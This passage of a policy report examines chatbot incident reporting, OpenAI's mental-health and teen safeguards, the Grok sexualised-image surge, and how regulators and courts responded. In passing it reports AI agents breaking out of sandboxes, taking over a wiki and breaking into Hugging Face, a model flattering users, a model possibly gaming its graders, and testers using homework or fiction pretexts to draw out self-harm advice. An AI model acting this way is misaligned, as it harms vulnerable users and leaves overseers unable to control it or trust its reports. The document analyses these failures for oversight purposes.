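Broad reporting duties can also give companies more reason not to look for problems. India's AI guidelines separate reporting from punishment by proposing a national incident database that carries no threat of penalties, and a committee advising its central bank recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage early disclosure. However, companies may ignore a duty if there is no penalty for breaking it. A compromise would be to penalise companies for hiding incidents but not for the near misses they report.

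The best scope probably depends on the product. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox or nearly deletes a database leaves a detailed log, and such events may be rare enough for officials to read about each one. Near misses in ordinary chats are too numerous and private for that, so regular totals would work better, if companies also supplied the number of conversations behind each total and a random sample with personal details removed. A faulty update like the one in the table would then at least appear as a sudden rise in one of the totals, provided the company was measuring flattery.

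California is considering a broader reporting duty. In November 2026, a state report recommended expanding incident reporting and letting the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and to require disclosure of incidents like the Hugging Face attack. The lower threshold would not by itself make a suicide linked to a chatbot reportable, because the harm would still have to come from one of the three kinds of conduct that SB 53 lists.

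## Repairing the product and checking the repair

Reporting rules don't cover most of the harm a chatbot can do, so developers largely decide for themselves what to repair and how to judge whether the repair worked. Much of the evidence on repairs concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI changed repeatedly after the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in 2025.

### Retraining the model

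On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to handle three kinds of conversation better: those involving psychosis or mania, suicide or self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company wrote guides to good and bad replies in each area. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's. OpenAI then trained the model further and measured the result in three ways, which OpenAI reported later that month:

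| Type of conversation | Poor replies in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | Poor replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Acceptable replies in hard tests, according to automated graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | From 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | From 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | From 50% to 97% |

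The automated graders showed a much larger improvement than the clinicians' ratings did. By the graders' count, the share of poor replies about psychosis and mania fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The two comparisons used different older models, which may explain part of the gap. The gap may also exist because OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to grade it, so the model could learn to give replies that score well. The clinicians' ratings are probably the better evidence, even though the clinicians often disagreed with each other.

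For real use, OpenAI gave only the reduction, not the rate before or after. A 65% reduction could mean poor replies fell from 20% of risky conversations to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

OpenAI also built a test from long, difficult conversations, because its safeguards had tended to weaken in long ones. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on this test. If that figure refers to single replies and failures are independent, someone who receives 20 such replies has up to a 64% chance of getting at least one bad one.

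Retraining for one problem can also leave related problems untouched. Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, worked with Stanford researchers to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions common among young people.

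A repair can also fail to carry over to a new model. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025, but in its replay study the rate of emotional reliance failures still more than doubled when GPT-5.4 arrived.

### Sending risky messages to another model

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a *safety router*, software that can switch a sensitive conversation to a model designed to handle it more carefully. Nick Turley, quoted in Willison (2025), said that routing happens message by message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked.

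Many false alarms are acceptable in a router, because the only consequence is that a different model replies. The switch still annoys some people, and Turley was responding to GPT-4o users who had noticed it and objected.

A router that judges each message separately can miss danger that builds up over time. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to catch this kind of danger. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a separate model. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

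OpenAI reported that safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others in tests that imitated high-risk situations within one long conversation. In tests where the danger built up across several conversations, safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in May 2026, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting values, which OpenAI did not give. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 40% to 60%, which would cut failures by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which would cut them by three quarters.

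Safe replies can't exceed 100%, so a 50% improvement means the model had previously replied safely at most two thirds of the time. At least a third of its earlier replies in these tests had therefore fallen short. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the failure rate in real use was presumably lower, but the 95% reliability reported seven months earlier clearly did not apply to every kind of long conversation.

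### Recognising and protecting teenagers

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of instructions, filters and settings, rather than a separate model, for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to people aged 13 to 17. The most detailed outside test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, which receives funding from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute nonetheless rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

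All the protections for teenagers depend on knowing which users are teenagers. Users can lie about their age, so OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would estimate each user's age from how long the account has existed, when the user is active, what they discuss and the age they state. Adults whom the system wrongly classifies as children can prove their age through an outside verification service.

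The institute's testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then posed as young teenagers for a week. They sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as puberty, summer camp and homework, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies, but no account switched to the teenage version. A few accounts over seven days can't show how often age prediction works for real children, who leave months of evidence, but a child who has just told the chatbot their age should be the easiest case to detect.

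Character.AI chose a blunter repair, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. A ban like this reduces exposure but doesn't make each conversation safer. It can prevent nearly all harm to the minors whom the company recognises, though some of them will switch to another chatbot, and it does nothing for those who pass as adults. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, so it may never publish a study of the ban's effects.

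ChatGPT also reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. In nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, the institute's testers saw two reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders therefore seem to track the length of a single chat rather than total time in the app, which is the wrong measure for a teenager who opens a new chat for every worry. The institute did not test whether the reminders make anyone stop, and OpenAI gave no figures on this in its account of the October update.

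### Alerts that may not reach parents

Parents who link their account to their child's can set *Quiet Hours*, during which ChatGPT is unavailable, and switch off features such as voice and image generation. They can't read their child's chats. Teenagers can get around Quiet Hours by changing the time zone on their device.

The most important control is the alert that parents may receive when software finds signs that a teenager may be in danger. A small team of trained reviewers decides whether to send it, and OpenAI aims to do this within an hour. At first the alerts mainly concerned suicide and self-harm. In July 2026 OpenAI extended them to teenagers whose accounts it bans for violent activity, according to *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta*, the Finnish version of its parental controls page. It added alerts about eating disorders on 10 September.

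The institute tried to find out what would trigger an alert to a parent. Its testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account, and posed as four fictional teenagers in crisis for between five minutes and an hour. One of them, a 14-year-old, repeatedly asked for a plan to end her life, but no parent account received an alert.

OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and added this to its help pages afterwards. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less than that and some for longer, so the objection weakens the result but does not invalidate it. If only six accounts had been linked long enough, six failures out of six would still suggest that such conversations trigger an alert less than 40% of the time.

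A three-hour delay matters much more to a parent who becomes worried one evening and links accounts that night than to a family that links them months in advance. OpenAI had reason to know about such delays, because the Family Online Safety Institute had found "delayed enforcement" when it tested the earlier controls in November 2025, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

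During weeks of other testing on older accounts, the Youth AI Safety Institute did receive four alerts. The two before the August launch came three hours and three days after the first sign of a crisis, while the two after the launch came within an hour. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on a long history of troubling conversations rather than on how alarming any single conversation is.

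A second test casts doubt on that explanation. In October 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group formerly called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, created four accounts for 13-year-olds in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. According to Brinsa, the researchers linked each account to a parent and waited at least a day before asking anything. The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, so an alert doesn't require weeks of history. The American and Canadian parents received nothing, although the researchers checked for at least five days.

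The three-hour delay can't explain those two failures. The software may have missed the conversations, or a reviewer may have read them and decided against an alert. Only OpenAI can tell which happened. The first would call for a better classifier, and the second for different instructions to staff.

Four accounts are also far too few to estimate how often alerts fail. With two failures in four, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%, and estimating it to within ten percentage points would take about 100 accounts. None of the four parents heard anything about eating disorders either, although the researchers judged half of ChatGPT's first answers on that subject harmful.

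### Did the answers improve?

The institute had just finished testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts before the August launch, and it repeated the same tests afterwards. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental health prompts called for a referral to some kind of help.

| Replies to the 201 prompts that called for a referral | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
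| Named a medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

The three-point fall in referrals of any kind could easily be chance. The ten-point fall in the share of replies that named a hotline is less likely to be chance, and most of it came from a few subjects. That share fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on drugs and alcohol.

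ChatGPT also asked questions far less often. Before the launch, nearly all replies to these prompts contained at least one question, often about whether the user was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% did. The new replies were about half as long, so the loss of some hotlines and questions may be a side effect of making the chatbot briefer.

The launch may not be the cause, because OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's everyday models on 6 August, partway through the first round of tests. The institute acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of the model change from those of the new teenage settings. Although the cause makes little difference to a parent, OpenAI needs to know it to decide whether to change the settings or retrain the model.

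The institute's reviewers thought much of the advice itself was sound. ChatGPT refused to give a 13-year-old a minimum number of calories, recognised fainting and a fluttering heartbeat as dangerous, and told her to see a doctor. It generally did not supply methods of self-harm.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm reached a much harsher conclusion. It asked ChatGPT the same 30 questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs from each of four accounts, and judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), ChatGPT recommended ways to self-harm and wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old. The researchers then spent up to 20 more minutes on each question that had received a safe answer, often claiming they needed the information for homework or fiction.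 By the end, 98 of the 120 attempts had produced something harmful.

The two groups were partly measuring different things. Some of the answers that the center counted as harmful for giving dangerous information also included crisis resources, so they would count as successes in the institute's table of referrals. A safe product has to refer users to crisis resources and also withhold dangerous information.

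The center chose questions likely to cause trouble and then persisted, so its 82% measures how well the safeguards resist a determined teenager, not how often incidents occur. It also says its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, which gives it a stake in the result. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the center doesn't apply its method consistently across AI products. OpenAI's own result isn't an incident rate either, since the company also selects hard cases and grades them by its own standards.

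The institute found one flaw that is clear without statistics. In a simulated crisis, a tester described hearing voices and going four days without sleep, and ChatGPT interrupted the conversation to ask which of two replies the tester preferred. OpenAI's GPT-4o update had already shown the risk of learning from users' approval, and a person losing touch with reality is a particularly bad judge of which reply is better.

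### How far a partial repair goes

Growth can outweigh a repair. If a repair removes a share r of poor replies and use grows g-fold, then

new total = old total × (1 − r) × g

The repair has been cancelled out when g reaches 1 / (1 − r). ChatGPT's weekly users grew about 1.5-fold between October 2025 and November 2026, from 800 million to 1.2 billion. The table uses three of OpenAI's reductions and adds a repair that removes half of all poor replies:

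| Reduction in the rate of poor replies | Growth that cancels it out | Total if users triple | Total if users grow 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (clinicians, psychosis and mania) | 1.6-fold | Up 83% | Down 8.5% |
| 50% | 2-fold | Up 50% | Down 25% |
| 65% (real use, suicide and self-harm) | 2.9-fold | Up 5% | Down 47.5% |
| 80% (real use, emotional reliance) | 5-fold | Down 40% | Down 70% |

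If OpenAI's figures for real use are right and the improvement has lasted, ChatGPT gave fewer poor replies in late 2026 than a year earlier, despite its growth in users. If the 39% reduction that clinicians found is closer to the truth for psychosis, that growth had already offset most of the benefit, and a modest increase in messages per user would offset the rest.

A safeguard that users have to switch on is also limited by how many of them do so. Suppose 100,000 teenagers in a week show signs that should trigger an alert, parents have linked 20% of their accounts, and OpenAI sends an alert in half of those linked cases. Then 10,000 parents receive a warning. Perfectly reliable alerts would raise that to 20,000, but the other 80,000 families would still hear nothing. Getting more families to link their accounts could therefore help more than improving the software, and the institute suggests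 requiring linked accounts for teenagers. But that would shut out teenagers whose parents refuse or who can't safely involve their parents.

Retraining and routing don't have this gap, because they apply to everyone by default. But that means a faulty repair also reaches everyone, as may have happened with the missing hotlines.

### What companies choose to disclose

Outside groups can test a few dozen accounts, while the company sees every conversation and alert. How well outsiders can check a repair therefore depends heavily on what the company discloses.

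The German wiki incident shows how a company can know about a failure for months without telling the public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents first wrote on the site on 24 May. Visitors from OpenAI's own network began browsing it on 21 June, and the agents' edits stopped the next day. The public learned of it 75 days later, from outside researchers. How soon others heard about this incident and the break-in at Hugging Face depended largely on how OpenAI staff classified them. OpenAI classed the wiki incident as misalignment, which it normally described in research publications such as system cards. It classed the break-in as a security incident and disclosed it the following day.

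OpenAI promised its disclosure framework on 5 September and published it 11 days later. The framework sets out which examples of misalignment the company will report, how it will decide, and what each report will include. OpenAI also introduced a process for staff to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The framework is voluntary and concerns the behaviour of models. An alert that never reaches a parent is a failure of the surrounding software or of a reviewer, so it would probably fall outside the framework.

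Other developers disclose such different things that no one can compare the companies' safety records. Anthropic's researchers published the share of Claude conversations that showed signs of distorting users' beliefs or actions, which gives outsiders a rate but no individual cases. xAI has published Grok's instructions, which helped journalists notice a change to them in July 2025. Google had published no figures on suicidal conversations with Gemini by May 2026.

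OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026 (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). Regular reports of this kind could settle much of the argument about alerts by giving the number of linked accounts, the number of conversations that the software flagged, the share that reviewers passed on to parents, and the typical delay, broken down by country. The institute also wants OpenAI to publish what triggers an alert. A reasonable objection is that teenagers who know the exact trigger can avoid it, but that doesn't apply to these figures.

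## Official and court action after a large failure

If a company's own repairs fall short, governments and courts can block the service, investigate or sue the company, change the law, or order the model off the market. Governments tried several of these measures after Grok made sexualised images of real people in the winter of 2025–2026, so that case is useful for comparing how fast they work.

### How many images Grok made

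Grok has a public account on X, where users can ask it to alter photos. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and users then flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in photos. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

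The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that later tested ChatGPT for Teens under a new name, each estimated how many were sexualised:

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children, including people in underwear or swimwear |
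| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million in nine days | 3 million in 11 days |

Both the center and the newspaper used AI to sort the images, and the newspaper's staff checked a selection by hand. Most of the gap between the two totals comes from what each group counted. The center's estimate for women alone was almost two million, according to an Independent article reposted by Newswav.

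The main figure has a sampling error of only about 30,000 images either way. It is based on 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The estimate for children is less certain because the center scaled it up from 101 images in the sample to about 23,000. Even if the center classified every image correctly, the true number could be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000.

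These estimates also count images, not crimes or victims. The center did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, and a picture of someone in swimwear may be humiliating without being illegal. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, a legal category that some of them may not fit. However, both estimates cover only what Grok posted publicly on X and leave out everything users made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

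By the lower estimate, Grok posted 43,000 sexualised images of women about every five hours. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted that many videos at its peak in 2023.

### What happened, and how fast

| Date (2026) | Days after 31 December | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 5 | The British regulator Ofcom contacts X |
| 8 January | 8 | X limits Grok's image tool to paying users |
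| 10–11 January | 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | 12 | Ofcom opens an investigation of X |
| 14 January | 14 | X stops Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothes; California opens an investigation of xAI |
| 26 January | 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation of X |
| 3 February | 34 | Britain's data protection regulator opens an investigation of X and xAI |
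| 2 December | 336 | An EU ban on AI systems that make such images begins to apply |

### The company's own restrictions

X's first restriction greatly reduced the number of images, but Grok had already posted 4.4 million. At the average rate for those nine days, each day of delay added about 200,000 sexualised images of women.

The restriction was also an odd safeguard, since anyone willing to pay could continue. The second restriction applied to everyone. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis, but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Neither restriction covered the separate app and website. The app reportedly still undressed people in photos after 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

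Outsiders could count the images on X because Grok posted them in public. Once users had to make them in private, nobody outside xAI could tell how far the total had fallen.

Later reports suggest the fix was incomplete. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented. Ofcom disclosed further restrictions on Grok in October.

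### National blocks

A government can block a service without knowing why the model failed or waiting for the company to fix it. Indonesia and Malaysia did so within 11 days of the surge, before X introduced its broader restriction. Both restored access within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards.

The effect of the blocks is hard to judge. X introduced its second restriction only three or four days after them, but it was already under pressure from several governments. A block also applies only to users inside the country, so someone elsewhere could still use the service to undress a Malaysian woman in a photo and share the result worldwide. Users inside the country can often get around a block with software that hides their location, and people who used the service harmlessly lose access too.

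Britain's procedure is slower. Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from it. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the law sets a high bar for blocking because blocking affects freedom of expression. That worry is reasonable for a site like X, which people also use for news and politics, but it makes a British block unlikely in the first days of an incident, which is when Grok posted the most images.

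### Investigations

Ofcom contacted X within days and used its legal powers to demand information the week after it opened the case. Almost eleven months later, it has not announced a decision. Ofcom last updated its page on the case, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), on 14 October. By then it had not reached the provisional stage, when it tells a company what it believes the company did wrong. X could then respond before Ofcom made a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

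The only concrete change from the investigation so far is that X immediately fixed a flaw, found by Ofcom, that let some accounts see pornography without proving their age. The flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection duties for now, without making a finding on them, to focus on illegal content.

A larger obstacle is the scope of Britain's Online Safety Act, which covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Grok's posts on X fall under the Act because other users can see them. But if someone makes an intimate image in the standalone Grok app and it never reaches another user, Ofcom generally can't investigate its creation as illegal content. Ofcom could act if the app published pornography without checking users' ages, and in February it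 was considering whether to open a case on those grounds. Criminal law partly fills the gap, because since 6 February it has been illegal in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent or to ask for one. That law holds the user responsible, not the company.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest ones to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three yearly risk reports, though Grok was built into the platform. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that the reports should have covered Grok, either as part of X or as a "related system".

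If she is right, X had failed in its duty before anyone made the first image, and the Commission would not have to determine how many of the millions of images were illegal. That should make the case easier to decide, but it was still undecided in early December. A platform that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide yearly sales.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his investigation of xAI on 14 January and two days later sent the company a letter demanding that it stop making and distributing such images. A letter like this warns of a lawsuit, but it is not a court order or a finding that xAI broke the law.

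Investigations can force a company to hand over internal records, which journalists cannot do, but they are far too slow to stop a failure that produces half a million images a day. Their main value is in what they might change before the next failure, and they must reach a decision to have that effect. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. A large fine might persuade a company that keeping its safety team that small would cost more than it saves.

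### The EU's ban

The EU also changed its AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or certain sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban on non-consensual images covers realistic images of an identifiable person that show either their "intimate parts" or sexually explicit activity, according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

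The ban covers apps built to make such images. Under the political agreement reached in May, it also covers systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A general image generator like Grok's can therefore violate the ban if it lacks these measures. Suitable measures include safe prompt design and software that detects abuse, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

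But the ban's wording might not cover many of the images that caused the outcry. A picture that Grok has edited to put a woman in a bikini doesn't show her intimate parts, and may not show her doing anything sexually explicit. The estimate of three million includes such pictures, so a company could follow the ban and still allow a large share of the images counted.

National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the EU's ban on AI nudification. On the day the ban began to apply, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The only one that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law. One day is too short to judge a ban, but this result would fit with authorities finding it easiest to reach companies inside the EU. The Commission has also asked Apple,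 Google and Meta how they prevent such tools from spreading. Working through these companies may be more effective than pursuing each site, because a site that loses its app and advertising also loses many of its users.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only had to enforce existing ones. For X, enforcing the Digital Services Act might have been enough. But that Act's strictest duties apply only to very large services, and the ten nudification sites together had just over six million visits from the EU in October. The new ban applies to them regardless of size.

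### Lawsuits by users' families

Private lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots have so far put more pressure on companies than regulators have. In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California court over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

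None of this is a court's finding, and both numbers could be true. The legal question is whether a defect in the product or carelessness by OpenAI contributed to the death.

In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Four concerned suicides, and three concerned people who said ChatGPT had caused them psychological harm. One of the three was Allan Brooks, whose chats Steven Adler had studied.

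A lawsuit can change a product long before a verdict. OpenAI announced parental controls within days of the Raine complaint. The company may have been working on them already, but a public account of one boy's conversations is hard to ignore. Complaints also disclose evidence that no incident report would make public.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A federal court later allowed the main product liability and wrongful death claims to go ahead, according to Wisner Baum, a law firm that represents families in such cases. The ruling assumed the family's allegations were true and found only that the claims were strong enough to proceed.

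In January 2026, before any jury had decided the cases, Character.AI and Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders, agreed in principle to settle several of the lawsuits over teen suicides (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Wisner Baum puts the number of settled suits at five. The terms are confidential, and the companies admitted no wrongdoing (Levine, 2026, *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*). The families avoided years of litigation, but the public and other companies did not learn whether Character.AI's chatbot had caused the deaths or what a court would consider a safe chatbot.

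Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company also said that AI entertainment had proved expensive to develop, so the lawsuits were therefore one cause among several. According to its statement *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it is looking for a buyer and will close the platform if it finds none. The chatbots remain online in the meantime.

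Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company, and families who have not been paid must claim alongside its other creditors. They can usually still pursue a solvent co-defendant such as Google. A family harmed by a start-up without a rich partner may get nothing, even if its case is strong.

Lawsuits also give companies too little reason to prevent harm if most victims never sue. If one death in ten leads to a lawsuit, half of those lawsuits succeed, and each successful family receives $10 million, then each death costs the company $500,000 on average. A safeguard that costs $1 million for every death it prevents would lose the company money, even though a court would value each life at ten times that. Lawsuits give companies even less reason to prevent harm like the flattery of April 2025, because hardly anyone loses enough to sue.

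### State and federal inquiries

Public authorities can act for people who would never sue. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting any company of breaking the law, so an order does not imply wrongdoing.

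States went from warning AI companies to subpoenaing one in about six months. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, urging stronger safeguards against flattery and delusional replies. A month later Kentucky sued Character.AI for allegedly leading children to harm themselves, the first such case by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). In June 2026 a group of states subpoenaed OpenAI. Unlike the letter, the subpoena legally required the company to respond or challenge it in court.

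A state can challenge a company's fix as well as the original failure, as Kentucky did in its complaint against Character.AI. The company had ended open-ended chat for under-18s the previous November, but the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that this left other harmful features in place, including one that let minors set up romantic and explicit stories between chatbots. A state can normally continue a suit to enforce its laws while the defendant is in bankruptcy, but it can't collect money outside the bankruptcy process.

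States could use a subpoena to answer questions that outside testers can't, such as why some alerts about teenagers never reached their parents. But the answers usually stay confidential unless the states go to court or publish a report, so parents deciding whether to trust the alerts may have to wait years to learn them.

### Forced withdrawal

The US government has shown that it can remove a model much faster than this. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July.

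Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, usually for national security reasons. The government can impose them without showing that anyone has been harmed, so the withdrawal is not evidence of an incident. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis published by Lawfare, describes the government's approach as a licensing system in practice. On that reading, the government acted because of what the models might do rather than anything they had done to users.

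The episode is therefore a poor precedent for a consumer failure like Grok's. It does show that a developer can withdraw a model from all users at short notice when the law requires it. Withdrawing a harmful chatbot this way would be faster than any of the investigations and broader than a national block. But it would also cut off everyone who depends on the model for work or support, and an official who can order it without showing harm could make a mistake without having to explain the decision. A narrower power would suit consumer harm better. It could let a regulator suspend one feature, such as photo editing, for a few days, and require the regulator to publish its reasons and a court to review the decision quickly.

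### Duties that begin at a number of users

Some laws try to prevent a large failure by placing extra duties on services with many users. The Digital Services Act's extra duties begin when a platform or search engine reaches 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the Commission designates it. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, sets a threshold of one million monthly visitors or users for its duties to label AI-generated images, video and audio.

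The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. This made it the first generative AI service subject to the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, elections and fundamental rights, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data, which could let outsiders check safety claims that only OpenAI can verify now.

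It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function each month, but someone who confides in the chatbot may never trigger a web search. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Vergnolle's argument about Grok and X partly depends on the same term, so the Commission's decision on Grok may also determine whether OpenAI has to assess the conversations most relevant to suicide and delusions.

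Designation was also slow. Agence Europe reported that OpenAI had announced about 120 million monthly users in the EU by October 2025, well over twice the threshold. The Commission took another ten months to designate ChatGPT, partly because it had to decide what kind of service a chatbot is, and the duties begin up to four months after designation.

### Reach or capability?

Other laws use capability instead, measured roughly by the computing power used in training. California's SB 53 does this, and so does the EU AI Act in its main test for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

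The argument for basing thresholds on reach is that most harm from consumer products comes from ordinary failures that affect many people. The flattering GPT-4o mattered because it was the model most people used, not because it was unusually powerful. Existing nudification apps could already do most of what Grok's image tool did, but Imran Ahmed, who leads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said they had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. A threshold based on computing power, like the one for SB 53's reporting duty, can also miss a small model behind a popular free chatbot.

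Basing safety rules on a service's number of users is also fairer to small companies. A service with 45 million monthly users can usually afford an audit, which weakens the objection that safety rules protect established companies from new competitors.

A threshold based on the number of users would miss some of the worst harms, which need only one user. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if it has only a hundred users. The threshold would also miss models still in testing, which have no users. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would have fallen far below it.

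A user threshold also doesn't account for differences in the incident rate. Suppose a general chatbot has 100 million monthly users in the EU and seriously harms one in ten million of them each month. Suppose also that a companion app has two million, many of them lonely teenagers, and seriously harms one in 100,000. The chatbot harms 10 people a month and the app harms 20, but only the chatbot has enough users to trigger the Digital Services Act's extra duties.

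A test based only on a model's capability or only on the size of its audience leaves out a large part of the risk, so it makes more sense for each test to trigger the duties that suit it. A highly capable model needs checks before release, whatever its audience. A service with a huge audience needs audits, regular figures on harm and a way to withdraw a faulty feature within hours, even if its model is unremarkable. Products aimed at children or people in distress need basic protections from their first user.

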